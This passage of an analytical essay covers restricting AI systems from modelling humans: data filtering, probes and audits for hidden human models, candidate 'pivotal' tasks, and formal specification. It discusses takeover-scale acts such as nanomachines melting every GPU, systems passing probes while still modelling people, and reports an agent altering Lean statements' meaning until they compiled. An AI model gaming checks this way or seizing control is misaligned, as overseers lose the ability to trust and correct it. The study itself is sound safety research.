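People wrote the text, so this reward trains the system to predict what people write, whatever subjects the developer chooses. A system trained only on papers about fluid dynamics would still learn which steps authors skip because readers find them obvious, and how authors describe a result they do not quite trust. It would have a limited human model, and the developer would have to decide whether that model was limited enough.

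O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) showed in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering can nevertheless keep some knowledge out of a model. They wanted language models with little knowledge of dangerous biology, and used harmless but related facts as a stand-in for the dangerous ones. Another language model first extracted a list of telltale terms from 24,453 biology documents. The strong filter then removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms, or 8.42 per cent of the main corpus and 9.36 per cent of the text for the final stage of training. A weaker version sent flagged documents from the final stage to a second model, which kept the harmless ones.

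The team trained models with 6.9 billion adjustable parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that such models process. They compared the filtered models with a model trained on unfiltered data and with models that had safeguards added after training. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the unwanted biology that required them to judge each possible answer separately. The researchers saw no loss of ability in other subjects, and the filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training.

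The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models for 10,000 further steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. The models substantially resisted this. Earlier safeguards, added after training, typically failed within a few hundred steps.

The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, write multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, which contained the answer, the filtered models performed well. A different safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it handles flagged material, prevented models from using the abstract this way. But no model the team tested could withstand further training combined with the supplied abstract.

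Under the deferral plan, a system could know nothing about its operators until one of them pasted an email thread into a task. A game-playing system could not understand the emails, but a language model trained on filtered data could, because most of the abilities that make it useful for technical work also let it understand a message about who is on holiday and who approves the budget.

Removing text about people from a corpus would also be much harder than removing text about pathogens. The blocklist for one area of biology removed about one document in twelve, even though that subject has an unusual vocabulary. A list for human models would have to include words such as "want", "believe" and "mistake", which appear in engineering reports as well as novels.

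O'Brien and colleagues noticed a related limit. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, their models did not reliably become harder to misuse. O'Brien's team suspects that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies that a model can learn from almost any text. If so, a filter might remove the findings of psychology from a model but leave most of its ability to predict how people react.

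### Checking that the human models are absent

However a developer builds the system, someone has to check it for human models, because Garrabrant's argument for the restriction depends on overseers being able to enforce it.

The simplest check is to audit everything that went into the system, including the reward code, the simulator, any pretrained component and any tool it can use. One team could read all of it for a game or a simulator, but auditors have to sample a large text corpus. If they read *n* randomly chosen documents and find nothing about people, they can be 95 per cent confident that the share of documents with such content is below roughly 3/*n*. With 30,000 clean documents, the limit is 1 in 10,000. A corpus of 500 million documents could then still contain 50,000 with content about people, about twice as many documents as in the collection from which O'Brien and colleagues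 took their telltale terms. Auditors will also find only what they recognise as information about people, and few would flag a turbine's access hatch as such.

Behavioural tests check what the system can predict about people. The results are hard to interpret, because a system that knows a subject well can predict much of what experts in it do, even without a model of them. AlphaGo Zero never trained on human games, but it often predicted professional players' moves because professionals often play good moves. DeepMind found that it predicted them less accurately than a network trained on human games, but beat that network at Go.

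A test therefore has to measure what the system knows about people beyond what it knows about the subject. Let *Y* be a person's choice, *D* the facts of the subject and *M* the system's internal state. Information theory gives the quantity

*I*(*Y*; *M* | *D*) = *H*(*Y* | *D*) − *H*(*Y* | *D*, *M*),

where *H* is the remaining uncertainty about the choice, in bits. (A fair coin toss has one bit.) Suppose that complete knowledge of Go leaves 3 bits of uncertainty about a professional's next move, and that reading the system's internal state as well leaves 2.9. The system then holds 0.1 bits about the player that do not follow from the game.

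Garrabrant thought a check for human models might resemble such a measure, and a participant in the discussion proposed subtracting physics and other background facts in this way. The formula does not quite capture the idea, because it treats anyone who knows the facts of a subject as also knowing everything that follows from them, which no real system or tester does. Garrabrant suspected that the right concept was something like "logical mutual information", which nobody had yet defined. To find out how much the subject alone predicts, testers would also want a second system that knows the subject equally well but nothing about people. But a developer who had such a system would not need to test the first.

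Asking a system to predict human mistakes is a good way to test whether it models humans, because knowing a subject is little help in predicting which mistakes people make in it. A system that can pick the wrong answer most pupils give to a question about fractions has learned something about pupils. Testers could also ask which flaw in a bridge design an inspector is likely to miss. Being able to predict that is close to the ability Kumar and Garrabrant feared.

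Even then, a high score can mislead. On the standard biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used, always choosing the longest of the four answers was right 46 per cent of the time, so they removed the questions that a model could answer by such tricks. A low score can also mislead if the system has an ability that the test's wording doesn't bring out. Testers can guard against this by training a disposable copy on a little human data and seeing how fast it improves. Very fast improvement suggests that much of the ability was already there.

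Developers can also examine the system's internal activity with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to detect one piece of information in it. To look for a model of human readers, they might collect pairs of proofs of the same theorem, one that referees found clear and one they found confusing. They would run the proofs through the system, record its internal activity and train the probe on half of the pairs to tell the clear proofs from the confusing ones. If the probe succeeds on the other half, and simpler cues such as length do not explain its success, the system probably represents something about what people find clear.

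A probe can detect information that the system does not use, and it can miss a human model that is spread across the network or rests on concepts that nobody thought to test for. One commentator on the 2019 essay warned that pressure to reduce the total amount of human modelling could produce systems that do less of it, but mostly in implicit ways that are hard to understand. Repeated checking could add to this pressure. A developer who retrains whenever a probe finds a human model will eventually have a system that passes, but it may pass because the probes miss the human models it still has.

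Audits, behavioural tests and probes can each reveal a human model, but they cannot prove that there isn't one or show that the system will stay ignorant of humans once it starts work. A system good enough at general science to complete a decisive task might infer a lot about people from the blueprints, error messages and corrections it receives, and a check made before deployment cannot detect what it will infer later. The checks also cannot show how much ignorance is enough. Nobody has measured how many bits of information about its operators a capable system needs to influence them, so a developer who found 0.1 bits would not know whether to continue.

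## Choosing a task large enough to matter

A system that passes every check for human models still has to accomplish something, or the developer has accepted the restriction for no benefit. The deferral plan calls for a decisive task, but few engineering feats are important enough to qualify, and most of those few involve people at some point.

### What makes a task decisive

Yudkowsky set out the idea on Arbital in 2015, using the word "pivotal". His original definition covered any event that would make a large difference a billion years later, including AI destroying humanity. In November 2021, an editor of the page narrowed the term, with his agreement, to events that make a large positive difference, because researchers kept needing a word for those alone.

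Yudkowsky's examples include copying human minds into computers and running them at speeds closer to an AI's, and enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than anyone else. Preventing anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence also counts, as does nanotechnology that gives the operators a direct way to achieve one of these outcomes. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, would be a great achievement but does not count, because the danger from AI would remain much the same.

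Yudkowsky's most useful counterexample is an oracle that reports whether a given statement has a proof from the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, the usual foundation of mathematics. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, an essay about misuse of the term, quotes his discussion of it at length. The oracle would advance mathematics, and mathematics can help alignment research, but Yudkowsky denied that the oracle was decisive, because it would be one input among many.

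If working out what can be proved makes up a share *f* of a research project's work, an oracle that does this part instantly speeds up the project by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). With *f* at 5 per cent, a twenty-year project takes nineteen years. The oracle is decisive only when *f* is close to 1, so that the project involves hardly any other work.

Yudkowsky contrasted the oracle with a machine that uploads human researchers, who could not be uploaded without it. The uploaded researchers could do decades or centuries of unhurried work on alignment.

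Yudkowsky wanted people to keep to the strict definition because anyone whose project turns out to matter less than they had hoped will be tempted to argue that it is still relevant. The essay complains that people now apply the term to anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. Yudkowsky said that even destroying every chip factory on earth would not qualify, since within a generation people would have rebuilt the factories or found algorithms good enough to run on old machines. One commenter on the essay replied that a six-year delay would qualify if somebody also had a plan that needed only six years. That exception matters here because the deferral plan would use the delay to work on value alignment, and the delay would be decisive if it lasted long enough to finish that work.

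Another commenter wanted to drop the concept. Engineers make nuclear power plants safe by adding many layers of protection, and the commenter expected most AI safety to come the same way. A commando raid on the control room could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster, but nobody would plan a plant's safety around commando raids. A defender of the concept answered that this rule of thumb doesn't help people recognize when a situation is an exception, and that AGI is unlike anything before it.

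The power plant example is a good argument against waiting for a single heroic feat, but it is less helpful to a developer considering the deferral plan. That developer accepts a large safety tax and needs large benefits to justify it, whether they come from one feat or several.

### Four tests for a candidate

The deferral plan narrows the choice further, because the system that does the work must know very little about people. A suitable task has to pass four tests:

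1. Somebody can state what counts as success without relying on human judgment.
2. The work does not require predictions of how people will react.
3. The result changes the situation by itself.
4. People can use the result without causing worse harm.

The task needs a clear measure of success because the system doesn't know what people want. It can work on a bridge that must carry 40 tonnes, but it can't know which bridge the town would like. The task also shouldn't require predicting people. If success depends on what people do next, a capable system will do better by learning to predict them, so the task encourages it to acquire the human model that the developer left out.

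The provability oracle shows that the result must change the situation by itself. It may also have to do so quickly. In a September 2021 debate about the difficulty of alignment, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, discussed what the first developers of AGI would have to do with it. Yudkowsky expected that, at best, there would be a period of three months to two years in which only a few actors had AGI. After that, too many people would be able to destroy the world with it, unless somebody had used that period to prevent this.

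The concern about worse harm comes from Kumar and Garrabrant. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, they suppose that somebody has solved theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing, and ask how anyone would get from there to a better future. Giving everyone, or even a few people, a superintelligent system that does not contain their values does not obviously lead to a future that realises those values.

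The tests conflict. Abstract tasks are easy to specify and don't involve people, but they rarely change much by themselves. Preventing dangerous AI everywhere would change a great deal, but it means stopping people who will try to evade any restrictions.

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration of how large a decisive task has to be is releasing self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of processor on which developers train most AI systems. He did not recommend this. Making the machines operate all over the world without hurting anyone would take far more alignment work than the easier task he had in mind but did not name. One reader also pointed out that chip designers would study the nanomachines, work out how they recognise a GPU, and design a processor that they miss.

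### Five candidates

None of the five candidate tasks below passes all four tests. The ones that could change the situation most are also the most dangerous to give to an AI system, while the safer ones depend on decisions by governments and companies. The ratings in the table are rough judgments.

| Candidate | Success needs no human judgment | No predictions of people | Changes the situation by itself | No worse harm from use |
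|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scanning and emulation | Scanning passes; emulation fails | Scanning passes; emulation fails | Passes if emulation works | Doubtful |
| Molecular manufacturing | Passes for a given product | Passes inside a sealed laboratory | Depends on the product | Fails without strict control |
| Theorem prover | Passes | Passes | Fails | Mostly passes |
| Verified software and hardware | Passes once people have written the specification | Mostly passes | Fails | Mostly passes |
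| Verifying an agreement on AI | Passes for the devices | Partly passes | Fails without an agreement | Mostly passes |

**Brain scanning and emulation.** In April 2025 the MICrONS project, a consortium of American laboratories, published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, covering about 200,000 cells and 523 million of the connections between them. Google and Harvard mapped a piece of human cortex of about the same size in 2024. These are the largest volumes of mammalian brain mapped in such detail, and a human brain is over a million times larger.

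The largest complete brain map is of the fruit fly, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human has about 86 billion. Correcting the tracing software's mistakes in the fly map published in 2024 took an estimated 33 person-years. At the same rate per neuron, correcting a map of a human brain would take about 20 million person-years, and human neurons are much larger and more tangled. A restricted system could usefully work on faster microscopes or better tracing software, since researchers can check a traced nerve fibre against the tissue.

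Emulating a mind takes much more than a map of its wiring. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and nobody has yet simulated everything the living worm does. People would also have to judge whether a human emulation was sane and still the same person, because an AI system that adjusted the emulation until it behaved properly would need an extremely good model of human behaviour. Even the raw scans could teach a capable system a great deal about people, so the developer would have to let it design the scanner without giving it access to the scans.

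Yudkowsky's original list of events included a further danger. A complete scan could reveal how the brain's cortex learns, and somebody could quickly use that knowledge to build an AI that does not share human values. Scanning might therefore cause the catastrophe before anyone had a working emulation.

**Molecular manufacturing** means building things by putting each atom or molecule exactly where the design requires it. The goal is easy to state because the specification can be a list of positions. In December 2025, researchers at the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing reported building a processor with 11 quantum bits around nine phosphorus atoms in silicon.

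A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. A machine that placed a million atoms a second would need about 1.6 billion years to assemble it. Making useful quantities therefore requires machines that make more machines. If one machine consisted of a billion atoms and could copy itself, 46 rounds of doubling would produce more than a gram of machines. Self-copying makes the technology powerful enough to be decisive, but it also means that an error or theft could do great damage.

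Biology offers an early example of both. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that they had used AI models trained on DNA, rather than human writing, to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of about 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses that could copy themselves. An AI system that does not model humans can still produce things that are dangerous to them.

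Ngo suggested using AI to make faster progress on alignment than people could. Yudkowsky replied that this would require a system to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He hoped that any survivors would have managed by using a superintelligence only to engineer nanosystems, which he considered lethally dangerous but less so than the other options. This supports leaving human models out of the first system, but it hardly suggests that the remaining work would be safe. People would still have to decide what to build with the nanosystems and who could use them, and their mistakes would be very hard to reverse.

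A **theorem prover** is the most advanced of the five technologies, as OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026 suggest. It is also the easiest to check and the furthest from being decisive. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if a system could save the world just by proving theorems, without having to explain them to people, research on that system would immediately take priority over everything else. He added that he would not know how to build it without killing everybody.

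As an example of what it would take, he imagined aliens promising to hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem about whole numbers. A system might then find the proof by memorising a vast number of shallow patterns through self-play, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. Outside this scenario, nobody knows of a theorem whose proof alone would have a comparable effect. People also have to choose what to prove and establish that the theorem describes something real.

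The two men also disagreed about whether mathematical ability would stay separate from other abilities. Ngo thought that a system could become far better than people at proofs without acquiring goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky compared this to building a machine that is very good at driving red cars but can't drive blue ones. He thought that the patterns people use to prove theorems are much like those they use to make tools and manipulate each other. The strong theorem provers of 2026 do not settle the dispute, because they appear to have learned from human writing as well as from mathematics.

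**Verified software and hardware.** An engineer verifies a program by proving that it meets its specification for every possible input. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of code. Its developers completed the main proof in 2009 after roughly 20 person-years of work. The Linux kernel, which does a similar job in most of the world's servers, passed 40 million lines in 2025. Verifying it at the same rate would take about 92,000 person-years.

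AI is reducing that cost. Bursuc and colleagues reported in 2025 that ordinary language models could write a program and prove it correct for 82 per cent of the specifications they tried in Dafny, a language designed for verification. In Lean the figure was 27 per cent. Most of these programs were short, but models have improved a lot since. Other tools look for flaws in existing code. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and fixed 43 of them. Those systems used language models, so a developer following the deferral plan could not simply copy them.

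People still have to write the specification, and a proof covers only what is in the specification. A proof does not stop an employee from reading a password to a caller claiming to be from the IT department. Secure computers would make almost any plan safer, because it would be harder for thieves to steal an AI system and for the system to break out, but a rival could still train an unsafe AI on a perfectly secure computer.

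**Technical means of verifying an agreement on AI.** If governments agree to limit how large an AI system anyone may train, each needs to know whether the others are complying. In a 2025 report on verifying international agreements on AI, Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent ways to check. One relies on security features inside AI chips, two on monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. They noted that many of the technologies had not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

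Checking a chip's location is an example of what physics alone can do. A trusted server sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly, and times the round trip. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. In December 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, confirmed that it had developed optional software for estimating where its chips are.

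A restricted system could help to design chips that reveal tampering, or prove that a monitoring device leaks no trade secrets. Engineers would not necessarily have to predict how cheats will respond, because they could assume, as cryptographers usually do, that any attacker will do the worst that the available computing power allows. This avoids psychology but still involves reasoning about adversaries in general, which Shah thought a developer should probably forbid. This approach also cannot find a secret, unregistered data centre.

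Governments have to negotiate the limits and decide what to do about violations. A good device could make an agreement workable if they have already agreed on terms and lack only a reliable way to check compliance, but it does not help if they do not want an agreement.

### Tools for a plan that people devise

In all five cases people have to turn a technical result into a safer world. Shah made this a general objection in his 2019 comment on Kumar and Garrabrant's essay. He argued that to carry out a decisive task, a system and its operators would together have to take over the world, or something close to it. A system without human models could not consider how society would respond to any step, so it could only supply new powers for a plan that people had devised themselves. Shah thought this would be particularly difficult, but admitted he had no strong argument beyond intuition.

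The dispute resumed during audience questions after Shah's 2021 conversation with Garrabrant. Ben Pace, who was relaying the questions, thought that someone who invented nuclear weapons in 1800 could have used them to shape events. Shah doubted it, unless the inventor already belonged to a great power. Donald Hobson, an audience member, imagined owning a magic map that destroyed any city he pressed on it. He could not see how to take over the world with it, even if he accepted enormous casualties. Pace suggested that the inventor might do better by providing so much value that others would let that person decide what happened.

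The magic map seems a strong argument for Shah's side. It would give its owner more destructive power than any army, but its usefulness would depend on who was frightened by the threats, who called the owner's bluff and who came looking for the map. A system without human models could not help with any of this. The objection is weaker for tasks that need little cooperation or coercion, which is a good reason to prefer them. For example, software companies can install a verified operating system without outmanoeuvring a government.

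In his comment, Shah described two situations in which research on human-model-free systems might matter. In one, a single developer makes a sudden leap in capability and uses the system for a decisive task. He thought this particularly unlikely, and added that the safety measures would have to be loose enough to let the system help. In the other, strong global coordination prevents anyone from building dangerous AI systems. He had no firm view on whether that was achievable, but guessed that others were pessimistic.

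Shah stood by this comment when he later reviewed the essay. He said he knew of two scenarios in which people deploy an AGI without human models and the future goes well as a result. He did not know whether anyone endorsed either as a plan, and he had serious qualms about both. He wanted any new version of the essay to give examples.

### What happens after the task succeeds

Joe Collman, another member of the 2021 audience, thought that the discussion of taking over the world missed the point. Gaining that much power would leave the alignment problem unsolved, and whoever had the power would still have to make the world safe, which he saw as the hard part.

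One reader of Yudkowsky's list had raised a similar worry about shutting down every rival AI project. The shutdown would leave one extremely powerful system that takes human orders, many governments eager to seize it, and a world in turmoil. Whether or not any one group should attempt this, even its supporters would need to know what to do afterwards.

Steve Byrnes, a researcher in the audience, asked Garrabrant for a plausible story in which a system that could not deal with people helped to solve alignment. Garrabrant said he had no good story for physics as it actually is. He began instead with a deliberately unrealistic example set in a different universe.

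A hash function turns any input into a short string of digits. It is easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse. Suppose physics gave unlimited computing power to anyone who reversed one particular hash. A system could then work on pure computer science until it found the right input, and anyone could check the answer by computing its hash.

People would use the unlimited computing power to run HCH, Paul Christiano's name for the kind of consultation among simulated people that Garrabrant had also imagined running on Jupiter. Developers today could at best train an AI system to approximate this tree of simulated people. Garrabrant thought that running HCH itself would be much safer, and that people lacked only the computing power and technology to do it.

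This is a direct reply to Collman. In the imaginary universe, an engineering result provides a safer way to get answers to hard questions, in addition to putting somebody in charge. Garrabrant concluded that whether a decisive task of this kind exists depends on facts about the world, and that nothing about intelligence rules it out in advance.

Collman was not satisfied with HCH either. He suggested that if HCH were asked whether it likes bananas, a simulated person with vast resources who cares about the world might decide that the question wasted an opportunity, and explain how to save lives instead. Garrabrant replied that the approximation has the same problem, and that he would not build an HCH out of somebody who thought that way. Hobson wondered why anyone who could upload people would use the tree when they could run a village of safety researchers for a virtual century.

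The hash example shows that a decisive task is possible in principle, but Byrnes had asked for much more than that. Of the five real candidates, brain emulation comes closest, because emulated researchers could work on the remaining problem. Verifying an agreement would restrain later AI for as long as the agreement lasted. Molecular manufacturing and secure computers do not answer Collman's objection unless someone uses them for a further step, and a developer who chose either would have to know that step before starting.

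## Stating the goals without the system's help

People leave a lot unsaid when they give each other instructions. Someone who asks a carpenter for a shelf above the desk does not add that it should be level and not block the window, because the carpenter knows how people use shelves and windows. A system that does not model humans lacks this knowledge, so its operators have to write down everything that matters to them.

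*Thoughts on Human Models* lists specifying goals among the difficulties of working without human models. Explicit goals usually leave out something people care about, which is one reason researchers prefer indirect instructions that let the machine work out the details. If the machine cannot model people, its operators, or other systems that do not model people, must specify each useful task precisely. The essay offers no way to automate this step.

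### From an aim to a set of specifications

Suppose the operators want a metro for a new city. Building a metro is hardly a decisive task, but it is a familiar example of the work involved in stating a goal.

The operators first break the metro project into technical subtasks, such as tunnels, signals, ventilation and a timetable. They themselves answer any question that depends on people, such as which districts most need a station. They give the system only the answer, perhaps as a table of how many journeys the metro must carry between each pair of districts. If a subtask still contains a word like "convenient", the operators have not finished this step.

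Next they write a specification for each subtask. For the signals, they might divide the track into blocks and require that two trains never occupy the same block.

Before the system starts work, the operators test each specification against solutions they know to be bad. The signal specification, which forbids two trains in one block, fails immediately because a metro that keeps every train in the depot satisfies it. The operators add that each train must reach the end of the line within 40 minutes. A train that runs through every station without stopping meets this, so they require a 30-second stop at each one. Then someone points out that the doors could stay shut. The operators should also try the specification on a metro that already works well, since a rule that rejects a good solution is wrong too. These tests miss any mistake that shows up only in solutions nobody has imagined, and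 the system will search among those solutions.

Once the system produces a design, a proof checker or simulator can determine whether the design meets the specification. The operators then have to reread the specification, because a solution found surprisingly quickly may exploit a gap in it.

Finally, the operators put the parts back together. The metro can still fail even if every part meets its own specification. For example, the signals may be safe only if trains stop within 200 metres, while the brake specification allows 250 metres on wet rails. To catch such mismatches, the operators have to state what each part requires of the others and confirm that the others provide it. With ten parts, they have 45 pairs to compare. Some effects, like vibration in a bedroom above the tunnel, depend on several parts together, so the complete metro also needs its own specification.

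### How much a specification leaves open

Shah argued in his 2019 comment that a system without human models would necessarily be less useful. He reasoned that selecting the behaviour people want from all those an AI system might have takes information, and that each bit halves the number of behaviours that remain. A criterion that a share *p* of the behaviours meet supplies log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a criterion that one behaviour in eight meets supplies three bits.

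*Thoughts on Human Models* uses mass transit as an example. Suppose the AI system can choose among 2²⁰ transit designs, or about a million, and the operators' written criteria for cost, travel time and safety together supply 12 bits of information. Then 2⁸, or 256, designs satisfy all the criteria.

Suppose also that passengers care about eight more features that nobody wrote down, such as lifts, good lighting and a station at the hospital. If each feature appears in half of the 256 remaining designs, independently of the others, then one design has all eight and one has none. A design chosen at random would have four on average. But if every feature costs money and the operators asked for the cheapest design, an optimiser will pick the one with none.

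Real problems leave far more designs open. A city with 100 possible station sites has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of stations, and the same 12 bits would narrow these to 2⁸⁸. This count treats all designs as equally likely. Shah noted that a more formal version would use the entropy of a probability distribution over behaviours.

Shah concluded that the most useful AI systems will be those that get the most information about what people want and interpret it correctly. But a system with a good idea of what people want already understands people well, so it has human models even if nobody built them in. A developer who withholds that information limits what the system can do. Shah illustrated this difference in capability by comparing Siri, Apple's voice assistant, with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

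The condition about correct interpretation explains why he worried that a strict measure of side effects would paralyse a system. A preference for low-impact plans gives the system only a few bits of information, but it might treat them as if they specified a single behaviour.

Operators can recover some of the information missing from the specification by examining the system's designs. They could ask for several very different designs that all meet the specification, find one they dislike and write down why. If each new criterion halves the remaining designs, eight rounds reduce 256 to one. But repeated rejection and revision also favours designs whose flaws the operators miss. The revisions also give the system information about its operators, unless each round starts with a fresh copy of the system.

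One participant in the discussion of the essay suggested a way to avoid writing so many criteria. People would label transit designs as good or bad, and the system would find many plausible explanations of the labels and pick a design that is acceptable under all of them. This might work well for transit, but it is value learning, which the deferral plan postpones.

A better reply to Shah is that some domains have short criteria that do not mention people. Even a critic of the essay granted that transit is unusually convenient, because measures such as reliability and travel time capture much of what makes a system good. Mathematics is even more convenient. A theorem may have thousands of proofs, but someone who only needs to know that it is true doesn't care which one the system finds. It is harmless for many solutions to meet the criteria if people would accept any of them. Shah made a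 partial exception for tool-like systems with formal specifications, although he expected their usefulness to hit a limit too.

This reply is weaker when the operators build something in the physical world, because they then also want to avoid causing other damage. Measures of side effects already depend on judgments about what matters.

Travel time has the same problem. Skipping a remote district with few passengers shortens the average journey, whereas minimising the longest journey might put a station there. Somebody has to choose between the two before the criterion looks objective. The deferral plan allows this, since it restricts only what the system knows about people, not what the operators know. But the operators have to notice every such choice and make it themselves. Shah's argument is therefore strongest against tasks such as molecular manufacturing, where people would object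 strongly to many of the things that meet a brief specification. It is weak against theorem proving, which is unfortunately the candidate task that would change the world least by itself.

### Costs and error rates

Before AI could help, verification was very slow. The seL4 project averaged about 435 lines of code per person per year, or two per working day. Besides proving the code correct, the developers had to revise the specification many times before it matched the behaviour they intended, according to Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman's *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026).

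Language models have made proofs easier to produce, so writing the specification now takes up more of the remaining effort. For *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues wrote specifications by hand for the 164 short exercises in HumanEval, a standard programming test. This took experienced researchers several person-weeks, or perhaps an hour or two per exercise.

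In one exercise, the goal is a program that sorts every third element of a list and leaves the others alone. The specification needs three conditions: the output has the same elements as the input, the other elements stay in place, and the elements in every third position are in ascending order. Without the first condition, a program could write a zero in every third position and still meet the specification.

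The team then had six language models write specifications for the same exercises. They tested each specification on correct outputs and on ten wrong ones, made by putting small errors into working programs. A specification failed if a model could prove that it accepted a wrong output. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28 per cent of the exercises, and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, on about 1 per cent.

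These scores probably understate how well the models write specifications. To pass, a specification also needed a proof that it accepted every correct output, and the strongest prover could prove this for only 30 per cent of human-written specifications. The newest models in the test date from late 2025.

Results are also poor for TLA+, a language that engineers use to describe systems with many interacting parts. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and Spencer, 2026) reports that the strongest model wrote a correct specification 16 per cent of the time, or 26 per cent when the researchers supplied the names that the test expected. Such figures depend heavily on the grading rules. When the researchers graded the same outputs by different rules, the share they counted as correct ranged from 1.7 to 10 per cent.

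Models have recently become much better at translating mathematics into Lean. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks. Lean accepted 87 per cent of the translations as well formed, but two language models acting as judges accepted only 58 per cent as matching the original's meaning. Human reviewers confirmed real errors in about four-fifths of the translations that Lean accepted and the judges rejected.

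One of the statements is that a set of matrices must contain the identity matrix if it contains the product of any two members and the inverse of each. A mathematician takes for granted that every matrix in the set has an inverse, but Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the translated conditions but does not contain the identity, so the translated statement is false.

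Showing the agent Lean's error messages raised the number of well-formed translations from 54 to 203, and the number that the judges accepted from 45 to 127. It also raised the number of well-formed translations that the judges rejected from 9 to 76. The agent had kept repairing its statements until Lean accepted them, in some cases by changing what they meant.

Working without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 83 per cent of their statements accepted by GPT-5.2, one of the judges, compared with 21 per cent for GPT-5.2 itself. Two other models, one of them Opus 5.5, reviewed the 54 well-formed translations that the judge had rejected and found real errors in only four. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations, so the overall error rates are unknown. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 may also have seen the textbooks in training.

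Despite those doubts, translating textbook mathematics will probably become routine. This is of limited help to the deferral plan, because the successful translators are general language models that learned from human writing. Operators who let one write their specifications would bring models of humans back into the process.

Someone has to check specifications written by hand, and careful readers often disagree. In Zhang and colleagues' study, pairs of human reviewers agreed on only 70 to 75 per cent of 69 rejected translations.

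A reviewer's rejections also become less reliable as specifications improve. Suppose a reviewer rejects 10 per cent of good specifications and accepts 10 per cent of bad ones. If 30 per cent of the specifications are bad, 79 per cent of the rejections are correct. If only 1 per cent are bad, 8 per cent of the rejections are correct. Operators who find that eleven warnings in twelve are false may well stop investigating them, even though a single bad specification could do great harm.

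### Proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker cannot check whether a formal statement means what people intended, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched five widely used collections of Lean problems, in 13 versions, for misstatements. They found 398 defects that a computer could certify, such as theorems with counterexamples and theorems whose conditions nothing could satisfy. Half were unproved axioms in a single collection, and the researchers counted different versions of the same problem separately, so the total does not give an error rate.

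Some of the risks come from Lean's conventions. Dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting three from two in the natural numbers. An engineer might define a bridge's safety margin as its capacity minus its load and ask for a proof that the margin is never negative. If both are natural numbers, the proof would succeed even for a bridge whose load exceeds its capacity.

In the best-known case, an AI system called Aristotle proved the Lean version of Paul Erdős's Problem 124 without help in 2025, but that version was weaker than the conjecture Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed until the system found a trivial proof. The Lean version of another Erdős problem required the wrong variable to be nonzero. More recently, Hansen's group made a similar complaint about the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result.

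Mathematicians can correct a faulty statement and start again, but operators who manufacture something from a faulty specification may discover the fault only afterwards.

A faulty specification can also be impossible to meet. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, but after the corrections one solved three and the other solved two. An operator who saw only the initial failures might have blamed the provers.

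The proof checker itself can have bugs. One in earlier versions of Lean let a command report success even though Lean's core had never checked the proof. At least three proofs claimed for the theorem prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect systems trained on rewards to find any loophole that raises the reward. A system can do this without knowing anything about people, so leaving out human models offers no protection.

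Another kind of error arises when whoever writes the specification has already seen the solution. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave language models a written requirement and a program that might or might not meet it. Of the 1,403 short programs in the test, 903 were wrong. Some of the models' specifications let wrong programs pass because the specifications were too weak or reproduced the program's mistake.

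The researchers also tried having a model work out the requirement before it saw the program, but this did not fully solve the problem. Formal specifications were worse at predicting whether a program met its requirement than a model reasoning about the program in ordinary language. Operators should therefore finish a specification before the system produces anything, though this will be hard to keep up once they start revising the specification in response to failed designs.

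### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to make specification practical appears to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme funded by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

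The plan has changed a great deal since then. In November 2025 ARIA abandoned an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that he expected general AI models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA put the money towards open-source tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It later cancelled a planned second round of work on physical systems and moved its practical projects towards cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

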